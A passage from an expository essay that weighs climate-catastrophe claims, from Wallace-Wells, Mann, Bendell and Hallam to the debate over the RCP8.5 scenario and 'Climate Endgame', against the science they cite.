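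The journalist David Roberts wrote one of the main defences of the article, for Vox. He examined the two scientific points in Mann's Facebook post and found "one close call and one error", and he guessed that these two points made up about a fiftieth of the article's factual claims. The reviewers found several more errors. Roberts also summarised the permafrost passage as saying that the carbon "is released as methane", and said this was true. By leaving out the word "partially", he made the mistake that Koven had warned about. If an experienced climate journalist could read the passage this way while defending it, many other readers probably did too.

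Roberts made a better argument about whether frightening articles are useful. Critics kept telling him that frightening news paralyses people. He answered that researchers usually test how individuals react to a message in the short term, whereas political change is social and slow. Even if fear works only when people also have hope, he wrote, a single article does not have to supply both. He thought people who were not alarmed enough outnumbered those who were too alarmed "by many multiples".

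Cass reported survey results that complicate that claim, with 39% of Americans seeing at least even odds that global warming would make humans extinct and only 6% saying it was not happening. People can give a pollster an extreme answer without worrying much in daily life, so Roberts may still be right about complacency. But a large minority already believed in a worse outcome than the article described.

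Wallace-Wells told Sierra Club that most people imagined about 2 to 2.5°C of warming and treated this median outcome as the worst case. He wanted them to think about the half of possible outcomes that were worse. Swain agreed that warming is more likely to be worse than expected than to be better. This can be true even if disaster is unlikely, but Sierra Club took it to mean that disaster was more probable than avoiding the worst.

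### Wallace-Wells's later assessment

After the IPCC published a report on 1.5°C of warming in October 2018, The Nation's *Facing the Climate Crisis* said that the consensus about "The Uninhabitable Earth" had changed. The report made a strong case that even modest extra warming is dangerous, but it compared 1.5°C of warming with 2°C, so it could not confirm the article's claims about 5°C or more.

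Wallace-Wells became more hopeful. In October 2022 he wrote in the *New York Times Magazine* that warming this century would most likely fall between 2 and 3°C, about half what people had expected five years earlier. He credited the falling price of renewable energy, global political mobilisation, a better understanding of future energy use and more serious policies. He still expected great suffering and disruption.

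He changed his forecast because of new expectations about emissions, not about how the climate responds to them, so he did not have to accept what the reviewers had said about methane or food. But the change supports those who had asked for probabilities. In July 2017 the technology writer Ramez Naam had already objected that business as usual used to mean 6 or 7°C of warming and now looked like 3 to 4°C, "and trending down".

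### Mann's argument against doomism

In his Facebook post, reprinted in Common Dreams' *Fear Won't Save Us* (2017), Mann complained that the article overstated the evidence and fed "a paralyzing narrative of doom and hopelessness". In an April 2024 talk at Harvard, covered in Harvard Gazette's *Forget 'doomers.' Warming can be stopped, top climate scientist says*, he also claimed that "bad actors" promote doomism to keep people from demanding change. Mann and the physician Peter Hotez developed the argument in their 2025 book *Science Under Siege*. His claims about the article's accuracy, its effect on readers and the motives of people who promote doomism each need separate evidence.

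Mann's main scientific example is methane. He said at Harvard that some doomers believe the Arctic has already released enough of it to make extinction-level warming unavoidable. They compare the present to the "Great Dying" about 250 million years ago, which killed some 90% of species. Some researchers attributed that extinction to methane from the ocean. Mann replied that neither the latest research on that extinction nor the evidence about today supports this view.

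Petrenko's comments in the 2017 review support him. Precise measurements of the air had shown no increase in Arctic methane emissions. An ice core study that Petrenko led had also found that old carbon, the kind stored in permafrost, contributed little to a rapid rise in methane when the climate warmed 11,600 years ago. Petrenko thought a large release improbable but could not rule it out. This is strong evidence against the claim that extinction is inevitable, but it does not count against Wallace-Wells's claim that there is a small chance of a very bad outcome.

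The claim is weaker when Mann applies it to "soft doomism". *Action on climate change faces new threat* (Mann and Hotez, 2025), an article drawn from their book, defines this as the view that cutting emissions will not be enough to prevent catastrophic warming. It gives the British climate scientist Kevin Anderson as an example and also names Hansen, who has declared the 1.5 and 2°C targets dead and has disputed mainstream estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. In 2017 Hansen had agreed with critics of the *New York* article that exaggeration like the article's "does more harm than good".

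Mann and Hotez respond to the soft doomists that rapid emissions cuts this decade can still keep warming below 1.5°C. Mann told his Harvard audience that the remaining obstacles were "entirely political". Someone who expects politics to fail could accept this and still think the target is lost. Mann and Hotez accuse Hansen of confusing pessimism about policy with climate physics. The distinction is useful, but a forecast of how hot the world will get has to account for both policy and physics.

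The people Mann calls doomists often reply that mainstream scientists have underestimated warming and have reasons to keep doing so. Anderson has said that much of the field avoids questioning the usual framing "for fear of loss of funding, prestige, etc." Eliot Jacobson, who calls himself a doomer, dismisses Mann and the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe as "hopium addicts". Under a repost of Climate Feedback's summary, a commenter using the name Survival Acres argued that published science is always years out of date and that nothing can now keep warming below 2°C. Publishing does lag, but the commenter gave no evidence that the lag hides an unavoidable catastrophe.

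Mann and Hotez answer Anderson by noting that deniers make the opposite accusation, that scientists exaggerate to win grants. "Logic dictates it can't be both," they write. The two accusations can't both be true of the same estimate, but one of them could be. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues had described a professional norm of restraint that could lead scientists to understate risks even if they weren't thinking about money.

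Mann's evidence that doomism leads to inaction is weaker. In a *Washington Post* article in July 2017, he wrote that "fear does not motivate" and often leads people to disengage, and he cited a study. Sierra Club checked the study and found its evidence more mixed, since it also described research in which people who were more afraid of climate change thought more carefully about their energy use. In the 2025 article, Mann and Hotez say that doom-mongering convinces many would-be campaigners that the cause is hopeless. Their examples are hostile posts by doomers about Mann and Hayhoe, which don't show that anyone has given up campaigning. At Harvard, Mann said more cautiously that doomism "potentially" leads to inaction.

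His 2017 article also argued against fear, whereas his later argument is mostly against the belief that it is too late. These are different, because a person can be very frightened and still think that action will help, as Wallace-Wells did. Experiments on frightening messages therefore cannot settle whether fatalism makes people passive unless they also measure fatalism.

The main evidence that opponents of climate policy promote doomism is that they would gain from it. Mann and Hotez argue that polluters and oil-producing states benefit when campaigners lose hope or attack leading scientists. They say that bots and trolls have encouraged the division and that sincere people then join in unwittingly. But they do not identify any bots, or any company or government that paid for doomist posts. Jacobson and the other people they quote appear to mean what they say. Records showing who ran the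 accounts that spread such posts would be much better evidence.

In 2017 the visible opponents of climate policy mocked Wallace-Wells's article and quoted the scientists who had criticised it, rather than promoting it as a reason to give up. Breitbart, a right-wing news site, accused him of trying to "force-feed" readers an apocalyptic worldview, and Fox News put the article first among the week's worst moments in the media. Opponents may use other methods on social media.

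## Deep Adaptation, mass-death forecasts and the twelve-year deadline

In "The Uninhabitable Earth", Wallace-Wells described what might happen by the end of the century if emissions kept rising. Over the next two years, climate activists heard more definite claims that society would collapse within about a decade, that billions of people would die, and that the world had twelve years to save itself. Many of them belonged to Extinction Rebellion, a civil disobedience movement that began in Britain in 2018. All three claims drew on published science or on remarks by senior scientists, but went further than either.

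### The argument of Deep Adaptation

Jem Bendell, a professor at the University of Cumbria's business school, spent a couple of months in 2018 reviewing climate science for the first time since he was a student in 1994. He concluded that it was too late to prevent society from collapsing, and that people should plan what to keep, what to give up and what to bring back. Readers downloaded his paper, *Deep Adaptation* (Bendell, 2018), about half a million times in its first year.

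Bendell's argument begins with evidence that the Arctic was warming quickly and losing ice, that methane was building up in the atmosphere, and that the IPCC had often underestimated the pace of change. He wrote that recent data were "consistent with" non-linear change, meaning change out of proportion to its cause. He thought this was probably unstoppable, because warming would cause further warming. Harvests would then fail, and hunger, disease and war would follow. He told readers that he meant "in your own life" and that they would "fear being violently killed before starving to death". In a 2019 blog post, he expected collapse within ten years in many, perhaps most, countries.

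Bendell first submitted the paper to the *Sustainability Accounting, Management and Policy Journal*, where he had been a guest editor. He later published his letter to the editor, which quotes both anonymous reviewers. One asked which literature the paper contributed to and found nothing new in it. The other noted that Bendell repeatedly called collapse inevitable "as if that was a factual statement", and worried that readers would become helpless and disengage. Bendell considered the changes they wanted either impossible or inappropriate. His own institute released the paper on 27 July 2018, the date of the letter.

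Bendell called the worry about helplessness a form of censure. He compared it to the reaction to Wallace-Wells's article, saying some environmentalists had ignored whether it was accurate. Some had, but sixteen scientists had also reviewed the article for accuracy. The reviewer comments Bendell quotes don't show that his own paper was rejected for being too truthful, as supporters sometimes claim, or that its science was bad, as opponents sometimes claim. The two reviewers were assessing it for a management journal, and in those comments neither checked his claims about ice or methane.

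### The critique from inside Extinction Rebellion

Three young scientists who belonged to climate movements, including Extinction Rebellion, did check those claims. In *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation*, Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt (2020) agreed that the world faced an emergency, that some form of collapse was plausible and that mass civil disobedience was justified, but they denied that anyone had shown collapse to be inevitable.

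Bendell had relied on Peter Wadhams, an Arctic specialist who expected an ice-free summer within a few years and thought the loss of ice would add about 0.4°C, or 50%, to the warming caused by carbon dioxide. Nicholas and colleagues cited a summary of several studies that put the effect of ice-free summers at about 0.15°C, and said that 0.4°C would require the Arctic to be free of ice all year. Wadhams had also predicted ice-free summers by 2018, but the summer ice was still there.

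They estimated that Arctic permafrost and seabed deposits released 2 to 10 million tonnes of methane a year, compared with about 100 million from fossil fuel use. Fossil fuel use, which people could still control, was therefore a much larger source than the Arctic deposits that had supposedly escaped human control.

They also objected to treating "non-linear" as a synonym for "unstoppable". They pointed out that a child's height increases non-linearly, but anyone who projected a newborn's growth forward would expect an 80-year-old to be 100 feet tall. A forecaster has to understand what is causing a trend to know whether it will continue.

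Here Bendell's conclusion went further than his evidence. Data that are "consistent with" runaway warming may be equally consistent with warming that people can still limit. Even if the warming were unstoppable, he needed a separate argument that governments, farms and trade would all fail, and Nicholas and colleagues found almost no such argument.

### Bendell's revisions and reply

Bendell released a second edition on 27 July 2020, thirteen days after the critique. *Denial and Alarmism in the Near-Term Extinction and Collapse Debate* (McIntosh, 2020) compared the two editions' abstracts. The original offered readers a chance to reassess their lives in the face of "an inevitable near term social collapse". Bendell changed this to "what I believe to be an inevitable near-term societal collapse" and added that the paper "does not prove the inevitability of such collapse".

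Bendell also revised the science. The new edition applies Wadhams's 50% figure to an Arctic that is ice-free year-round, as the critics had said it should, and mentions that some scientists expect less warming. He also dropped a passage citing Arctic News, a blog that had projected as much as 10°C of global warming by 2026. The critique may not have prompted all of these changes, because Bendell had already promised two corrections and two clarifications in February 2020, after an exchange with the NASA climatologist Gavin Schmidt (no known relation to the critique's co-author). He considered them immaterial to his main points.

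His reply to the critics, *Criticise Deep Adaptation start here*, appeared on openDemocracy, which had also published their essay. He counted 26 misrepresentations. For example, he said he had never opposed cutting emissions and had called ambitious cuts "more critical than ever". He also denied claiming that the Arctic seabed was already releasing significant amounts of methane. His wording supports him, since he had written only that the data were consistent with methane from the oceans, which "could" come from frozen deposits. But that hedging makes the original abstract harder to defend, because he had called the conclusion inevitable while hedging its premises.

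Bendell then rejected "doomism", a word Mann also uses, as "an undefined pejorative label". In *Staying Curious During Collapse*, Bendell noted that Nicholas was affiliated with the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and argued that the nuclear sector has an interest in marginalising the more alarming readings of climate science. The affiliation is worth knowing, but it does not affect how much warming an ice-free summer would cause.

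### Roger Hallam's six billion deaths

Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, gave his best-known forecast on the BBC interview programme *HARDtalk* in August 2019. According to a transcript of the broadcast (BBC World News, 2019), he said that there "could be only a billion people left" in 50 to 70 years. Within a few minutes, he was presenting this possibility as a scientific prediction. He said he was talking about "the slaughter, death and starvation of six billion people this century", and added, "That's what the science predicts."

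Hallam had used a similar figure in his manifesto, *Common Sense for the 21st Century*, and attributed it to "one recent scientific opinion". McIntosh followed the footnote to a 2017 paper by the climate scientists Yangyang Xu and Veerabhadran Ramanathan, and found no such claim. Xu and Ramanathan had proposed labelling warming above 5°C "unknown", a category that included threats to human existence, and Hallam added the number of deaths himself.

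Bendell cited the same paper for a 20% chance of human extinction this century. The university's announcement of the paper had described a one-in-20 (5%) chance of warming that would be catastrophic or worse by 2050. Catastrophic warming is also not the same as extinction, so Bendell may have misread the figure.

Hallam's number is closer to a remark by Johan Rockström, a leading Earth system scientist. In May 2019 the *Guardian* quoted him as saying that, in a world 4°C warmer, it was difficult to see how "we could accommodate a billion people or even half of that". *Climate Emergency and Harlan Howard's "three chords and the truth"* (2021), a personal blog post by riverseek, recounts that Rockström said he had been misquoted and that the newspaper changed "a billion people" to "eight billion people". The corrected remark suggests room for perhaps four billion people instead of half a billion.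 The blogger found the change suspicious because Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, Rockström's predecessor at the Potsdam Institute, had put the carrying capacity of a 4°C world below one billion in 2011. Both men were judging how many people the planet could support, not forecasting deaths by 2100.

Science Feedback, which had reviewed Wallace-Wells's article in 2017, asked four scientists about Hallam's claim. Amber Kerr, an agricultural researcher at the University of California, Davis, considered a bad case in which staple crop yields fell by 10 to 20% while populations grew quickly and politics was unstable. She found it hard to see how more than the low hundreds of millions could die. Patrick Brown of San Jose State University explained that forecasts of lower yields usually compare future yields with what they would be without climate change, not with today's. Harvests can therefore be larger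 than today's and still count as lower in these forecasts. Ken Caldeira of the Carnegie Institution knew of no good peer-reviewed analysis that found a substantial probability of six billion deaths.

Peter Kalmus of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory agreed that science did not predict six billion deaths, but called the claim "unrateable". He did not see how anyone could confidently rule out so many deaths, especially if climate change led to nuclear war. His warning is fair, since models of crop yields leave out wars. It would support saying that nobody can rule out a catastrophe on this scale, which is much weaker than Hallam's claim.

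### One billion, then four billion

Hallam later used other figures. In a 2023 BBC interview, he read from a peer-reviewed paper by engineer Joshua Pearce and musicologist Richard Parncutt that estimated roughly one billion deaths if warming reaches 2°C. Lynas (2023), an environmental writer who admires Hallam and has given evidence in court for Extinction Rebellion activists, traced the figure to an earlier paper by Parncutt.

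Parncutt had started with about 10 million deaths a year connected with poverty. In his best case, warming would raise this by 30%, or 3 million a year, which makes 300 million over a century. In his worst case, several effects of warming would each kill 10 million people a year, for a total of about 3 billion. He then took the logarithmic midpoint:

√(300 million × 3 billion) ≈ 950 million, or roughly 1 billion

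The calculation is correct, but Parncutt cited no study that measured either the 30% or the 10 million a year. He called his figures order-of-magnitude estimates. Lynas called them guesses, and noted that Hallam described the billion deaths as "effectively locked in" and spoke of "the objective reality of physics".

Hallam's most recent campaign is called 4 Billion Dead. According to climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check* (2026), by the climate scientist David Armstrong McKay, Hallam has said that the British insurance sector calculated that 4 billion people could die at 3°C, and that this was "the minimum". The number comes from a 2025 report by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter, which included a sample dashboard for tracking climate risk. A table in the appendix defined "extreme" risk as more than 4 billion deaths and 3°C or more by 2050. The report labelled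 the table illustrative and "not a prediction or central scenario", and one of its authors confirmed to Armstrong McKay that the death figure was not based on any scientific analysis.

| Hallam's claim | Where the number came from | What the source offered |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion deaths this century (2019) | Hallam's extrapolation, with a footnote to Xu and Ramanathan | No estimate of deaths |
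| 1 billion deaths at 2°C, "locked in" (2023) | Pearce and Parncutt | The midpoint of two rough guesses |
| At least 4 billion deaths at 3°C (2026) | Actuaries and the University of Exeter | An illustrative worst case |

The *Guardian* had also misread the table, reporting the 4 billion deaths without saying that they were illustrative. Hallam says a court that tried activists from Just Stop Oil, another group he co-founded, accepted the number as an agreed fact.

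David Spratt, whose work Bendell cites as evidence that the IPCC understates climate risk, was among those who objected. In *Could Four Billion People Die at 3°C?*, Spratt (2026) notes that the same table also lists 2 billion deaths at 2°C. He expects 2°C around 2040, so that figure would mean about 130 million deaths a year until then. The Lancet Countdown, which tracks climate and health, estimates 546,000 heat-related deaths a year, not all of them caused by climate change. Spratt told people working on the campaign about the problem, but by his account the decision had already been made. He does think billions of deaths at 3°C are a reasonable worst case, perhaps over many centuries.

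### Where the twelve years came from

The twelve-year deadline has a firmer scientific basis than Hallam's numbers. The IPCC reported in October 2018 that in modelled pathways limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, net carbon dioxide emissions fall about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach zero around 2050. Since 2030 was twelve years away, the *Guardian* announced, "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". In January 2019 the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that the world would end in twelve years "if we don't address climate change". She later said she had not meant it literally.

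The IPCC had worked backwards from a temperature limit, and a different limit changes the result. In most pathways that keep warming below 2°C, emissions fall by about 25% by 2030 and reach zero around 2070. 2030 is a date on a schedule for reducing emissions, and the IPCC did not forecast a sudden breakdown in the climate that year.

A separate calculation gives a similar number of years:

years left = carbon dioxide that people can still emit ÷ emissions per year

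The IPCC estimated that people could emit another 420 billion tonnes of CO2 and still have a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C, or 580 billion tonnes for an even chance. Annual emissions were about 42 billion tonnes, so at a constant rate people would emit those amounts in 10 or 14 years. After that the world would probably miss the 1.5°C limit, but it could still avoid warming of 1.6 or 2°C.

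Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist and one of the report's authors, criticised the slogan in *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric*, an April 2019 article for The Conversation. He wrote that the planet had warmed by about 1°C and was warming by about 0.2°C per decade, so it would reach 1.5°C around 2040. It might do so by 2030 if the true figures were at the high end, but most people would not experience another quarter of a degree as Armageddon. He also thought the slogan could make people complacent by suggesting they had twelve years to start cutting emissions, when emissions had to start falling at once to meet the 2030 figure.

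Hallam's *HARDtalk* interview shows how easily a deadline for action becomes a predicted date of collapse. When Sackur challenged him, Hallam said that without major economic change in the next ten years "we're heading for catastrophe". Elsewhere in the interview he said "we're facing mass starvation in the next ten years", which puts the disaster itself within that decade.

### The defence that moderation had failed

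Hallam replied to complaints about his bleakness by saying that gentler campaigning had not worked. He spoke of "30 years of failure" by governments, elites and campaigners, including himself, and said emissions had risen 60% since 1990. He compared himself to a doctor who has to tell a patient they have cancer, and argued that people who go through depression and rage "come out and decide to do things". An activist friend of McIntosh's defended Bendell on similar grounds, saying he brought people to a breakdown from which they could move on to new ways of living.

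The protests did get attention. In April 2019 activists blocked some of London's busiest routes over 11 days, according to the BBC's *Extinction Rebellion plans more mass disturbances*, and police made more than a thousand arrests. Parliament declared a climate emergency on 1 May, and in June Britain adopted a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050. Hallam told an audience at the law firm Mishcon de Reya that even Greenpeace accepted the movement had changed the national debate more in two weeks than Greenpeace had with its large annual budget. Lynas thinks Extinction Rebellion helped bring about the net zero target.

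The London protests may have made the law easier to pass, but they did not start the process. The government had asked its climate advisers in October 2018, six months before the protests, to consider a net zero target. The law also set the target for 2050, while Extinction Rebellion had demanded 2025. Hallam cited as evidence of public support that 67% of Britons now agreed there was a climate emergency, and said they had had no opinion on it before April. He gave no earlier poll on the same question, so we can't tell from the figure how many people changed their minds. He won 924 votes when he stood in London in that year's European elections.

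The forecasts of mass death are even harder to credit for Parliament's action. Hallam made his *HARDtalk* claim in August, after Parliament had acted, and the April protesters had also blocked roads and filled the news for days. Nicholas and colleagues, who were delighted by the movement's success, thought Bendell's message undermined the reason for protesting. They argued that if society were certain to collapse, pressuring governments that would soon fall apart would make little sense.

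### As the dates approach

Some of the predicted dates have now arrived. Guy McPherson, a retired ecologist whom Bendell cited on the possibility of extinction, said in 2018 that there would be "no humans on Earth by 2026". He had earlier predicted the end of civilisation by 2018. The 10°C of warming that Arctic News said was possible by 2026 has not happened either. Spratt, who expects faster warming than many scientists do, puts average warming for 2023–25 at just above 1.5°C.

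In 2019 Hallam said the global economic system had ten years before it destroyed itself. In March 2023, according to Novara Media's *Billions Will Die If They Don’t Listen to Us* (2023), he said political systems had "less than ten years" before hundreds of millions of refugees brought them down. The two predictions describe slightly different events, and neither deadline has expired, but a listener who heard both interviews would reasonably think that collapse had stayed about ten years away.

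The 2030 date is different because it is a target, and missing it would not mean the scientists were wrong. Global emissions are no lower than in 2018, so making the same cut in the roughly four years left, instead of twelve, would take annual reductions three times as large. The three-year average above 1.5°C does not formally breach the limit, which scientists judge over decades, but it suggests that the world will pass 1.5°C without the sudden collapse that some people associate with it.

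Jim Skea addressed that association in July 2023, just after his election as chair of the IPCC. He told *Der Spiegel* that the world would not end if it warmed by more than 1.5°C, though it would be more dangerous. He also told the German news agency dpa that constantly telling people they are doomed to extinction paralyses them. This repeats Mann's claim about motivation without adding evidence for it. Skea's point about 1.5°C rests on the IPCC's findings that damage increases with each fraction of a degree.

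Climate campaigners who used the twelve-year slogan carefully can say in 2030 that governments missed a target, but many of their listeners will remember a deadline for saving the planet. Those listeners may conclude that the warning was false or that it is too late to act. Allen had suggested describing climate change as "a festering injustice", which will be just as accurate in 2031, instead of as an emergency with a cut-off date.

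## Worst-case scenarios in climate research: RCP8.5 and Climate Endgame

Bendell and Hallam were outsiders whose claims went beyond the climate science they cited. Climate scientists had a similar argument among themselves, in peer-reviewed journals, about RCP8.5, a scenario that hundreds of their papers had described as the expected future.

Researchers published the scenario, called RCP8.5, in 2011 as one of four "representative concentration pathways", which set the amount of greenhouse gas in the air for each year of a climate model run. The 8.5 is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other human influences would be adding to the planet by 2100.

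### What RCP8.5 assumes

RCP8.5 describes a world with no climate policy, fast population growth and slow technical progress, in which people return to coal and carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, put coal use in 2100 at 6.5 times the level when he was writing. Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi (2017) counted a fivefold increase and called it "exceptionally unlikely". They doubted that the world had enough recoverable coal for a scenario in which people turn it into vehicle fuel once oil runs short. The IPCC's 2013 report projected that RCP8.5 would warm the planet by 4.3°C by 2081–2100, with a likely range of 3.2 to 5.4°C.

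These assumptions seemed less strange in 2011, when global emissions had grown by 30% in ten years, coal use had grown by nearly 50%, and solar power was still expensive. Even so, the designers chose RCP8.5 as a high case, with a stronger warming effect than about 90% of the no-policy scenarios in the literature.

Climate modellers had practical reasons to want such a scenario even if it was unlikely. Their models need so much computing time that each group can run only a few scenarios, so it helps if these are far apart. A strong scenario also makes the effects of warming easier to detect. If chance alone can shift a region's average temperature by 0.5°C from one decade to the next, a warming of 4°C is eight times as large as that noise. A warming of 1°C is only twice as large, and telling its effects from chance would take many more simulations. RCP8.5 also resembled the highest scenarios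 in earlier IPCC reports, which made new results easier to compare with old ones.

### How it became "business as usual"

The label came from the scientists who created RCP8.5. In their 2011 paper, Keywan Riahi and his colleagues called it "a high-emission business as usual scenario", meaning one at the upper end of possible futures without climate policy. Other researchers dropped the qualification. Riahi later told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer.

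The design of the four scenarios encouraged the mistake. Only RCP8.5 came from a model run with no climate policy, so researchers who wanted to show what policy could achieve compared it with one of the others. Richard Moss and colleagues, who planned the scenarios, had warned against this comparison because the four came from different models with different assumptions about population and technology. A fuller set, with a range of no-policy futures, was due for the 2013 IPCC report but did not appear until 2017. In that set, only one of five storylines about society could produce emissions as high as RCP8.5's. An intermediate one reached a radiative forcing of about 6.5 watts per square metre.

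By then journalists were also using the phrase. Wallace-Wells took his 8 degrees of warming from the high end of a "business-as-usual" projection, which was probably already based on an extreme scenario.

### Hausfather and Peters, and the replies

In January 2020 *Nature* published *Emissions*, a commentary by Zeke Hausfather, then at the Breakthrough Institute in California, and Glen Peters of the Norwegian climate research centre CICERO. They asked colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They argued that RCP8.5 had become less plausible every year, as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off. They did not want researchers to stop studying high emissions, and wrote that their point "does not make climate action less urgent".

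Some climatologists were unhappy with the commentary. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, compared it to an earlier piece by Hausfather, which said that business as usual would probably lead to about 3°C of warming rather than the usually cited 3 to 5°C. Mann wrote that a *Wall Street Journal* article dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on that piece. Three years earlier, opponents of climate policy had used Mann's own criticism of Wallace-Wells in much the same way. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was calmer. He wrote that if the only result was that people stopped saying "business as usual", that was fine with him, "but just not very substantive".

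The most direct challenge came that August, when Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) published *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1% of RCP8.5's. They also thought RCP8.5 was the best match up to 2050 under current and stated policies. Their employer, Woodwell Climate Research Center, announced that a scenario "long dismissed as alarmist or misleading" was the closest to reality.

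Cumulative emissions are sensible to measure because they largely determine how much the planet warms, but they are a weak test of a scenario's later decades. If emissions grow by 1.4% a year, they triple in 80 years, but their running total is only about 7% higher after ten years than if they had stayed constant, compared with over 80% higher after 80 years. A match over the first 15 years is therefore weak evidence about 2100, and other scenarios may pass the same test as RCP8.5. On the same measure, two of the more moderate scenarios in the 2017 set matched near-term emissions much better than that set's version of RCP8.5. Annual emissions had already begun to depart from RCP8.5 in the early 2010s and have since been closer to RCP4.5, one of the two middle pathways.

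Defenders of RCP8.5 also argued that thawing soils and other natural sources might add greenhouse gases that the scenarios leave out. In 2019, Hausfather reported one test of this. When researchers gave climate models RCP8.5's emissions and had them calculate the concentrations, the resulting radiative forcing was 8.75 watts per square metre instead of 8.5. The difference is small, but the models of the time represented permafrost poorly.

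Experts also disagreed about how likely RCP8.5 was. One study, co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus, estimated a 35% chance that the world would exceed it by the end of the century. Energy specialists in a survey gave it a 5% chance assuming no climate policy, so their overall figure would have been lower. In 2024, *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* estimated a chance well below 1% that emissions in 2100 would exceed those of RCP8.5's successor.

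### Two degrees of difference

In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model, so their warming can be compared. The last column of the table subtracts 1.5°C, roughly the warming so far.

| Scenario | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) | Warming still to come |
|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 (2011) | 4.9°C (3.7–6.5) | 3.4°C |
| SSP5-8.5, its successor (2017) | 4.6°C (3.5–6.2) | 3.1°C |
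| New "High": governments roll back climate policy | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) | 1.8°C |
| New "Medium": policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) | 1.4°C |

The world in 2100 would be 2°C hotter under RCP8.5 than under current policies, and the warming between now and then would be about 2.4 times as large. A study of crops or floods that used RCP8.5 as its expected future therefore described a much hotter world than the one current policies lead to.

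Climate policy and cheap solar panels explain only part of the 1.7°C difference in warming between SSP5-8.5 and current policies. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) used the average of the old no-policy scenarios, about 3.5°C, as a fairer starting point. By that measure, real progress accounts for about 0.7°C of the difference, or 40%. The other 60% is warming that was never likely to happen. They admit that nobody can know what the world would have done otherwise, but two independent estimates from before the 2015 Paris climate agreement also put warming without new policies at 3.5 or 3.6°C.

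### What the new scenarios did with the high end

The comparison draws on seven scenarios for the next generation of climate models, which will inform the next IPCC report. Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends in emissions. The new High scenario includes emissions of about 3,820 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100, half as much as SSP5-8.5. This is the first time in four generations of models that the top of the range has fallen.

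They use "plausible" to mean having a non-negligible likelihood, and they call this a subjective judgement. They kept a High scenario so that researchers could still study what happens if climate policy largely fails, but said it is not "business as usual". They did not assign a probability to any scenario, arguing that experts do not agree on the assumptions such estimates need. That choice is defensible, but it leaves readers to supply their own likelihoods, which caused trouble when RCP8.5's designers also gave none.

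The revision also contained bad news at the low end of the range, where no scenario now keeps warming below 1.5°C throughout the century.

Detlef van Vuuren, who coordinated both the old and the new scenarios, told Carbon Brief, a climate news site, that RCP8.5 had "never been a likely outcome". Chris Smith, a co-author of the new set, said it was not implausible in 2010 but that changes in the world since then had made it implausible. The two statements are compatible, since a plausible outcome can be unlikely. In Carbon Brief's *Prof Detlef van Vuuren* (2026), he compared using RCP8.5 to allowing for traffic jams on the way to Paris. A driver who arrives on time was not wrong to consider them. He added that he lives in the Netherlands and wants his government to plan its dikes for something worse than the best guess.

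Lower emissions do not rule out RCP8.5's temperatures. If the climate proves more sensitive than expected, warming under the High scenario could pass 4°C by 2100, which is within RCP8.5's range. By 2150 the High scenario has about the same warming effect as RCP8.5 has in 2100. The High scenario's plausibility depends on the peculiar assumption that climate change does no damage to economies or farming. Modellers leave the damage out so that later studies don't count it twice, but a world heading for 4°C might burn less coal because it would be poorer.

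### Climate Endgame

Researchers disagreed about whether scientists overused or neglected the worst case. In August 2022, Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and ten co-authors, including Rockström and Schellnhuber, published *Climate Endgame* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They asked whether climate change could lead to worldwide collapse or even human extinction, and called the subject dangerously underexplored. They noted that IPCC reports concentrated on warming below 2°C.

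Kemp and colleagues proposed a research programme on mass extinction, on how warming could cause large numbers of deaths, and on how famine, conflict and financial crises might trigger one another. They also wanted the results combined with other global dangers in a single assessment. They did not forecast a collapse, but reasoned that careful risk management has to include bad outcomes even when they are improbable. They applied Szilard's kind of caution to what scientists should study, not to what they should tell the public.

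Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied that October in the same journal with *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. Justin Ritchie had already challenged RCP8.5's coal assumptions, and Roger Pielke had long criticised its use. All three agreed that researchers should study catastrophic scenarios and that society should give priority to avoiding them, but they denied that such scenarios were neglected. They wrote that IPCC reports and public debate already overemphasised such scenarios, with RCP8.5 as an example, and that history showed the risks of exaggerating the likelihood of calamity.

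Kemp's group defended their position in a reply whose title calls catastrophic climate risks "neglected, plausible, and safe to study". Both sides could be right about neglect, because they were counting different things. A study that applies RCP8.5 to wheat yields is about extreme warming, but it usually does not cover what happens if several exporters ban grain sales in the same year and two of them go to war. Climate journals could easily contain too many papers on 4 or 5°C of warming and too few on how societies break down. Better research on societal breakdown would not need RCP8.5, since some societies might fail at 3°C.

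Another concern is how research on worst-case scenarios affects audiences. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, thought the research was needed but feared that it would make climate change look unsolvable and lead people to give up. They wanted communities to help design solutions. Kemp and colleagues, who wrote *Climate Endgame*, replied that democratic climate action and the study of extreme risks "are not in tension". The research may well affect people differently from newspaper headlines about it, and the exchange produced no new evidence about either effect.

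### The argument over "tipping points"

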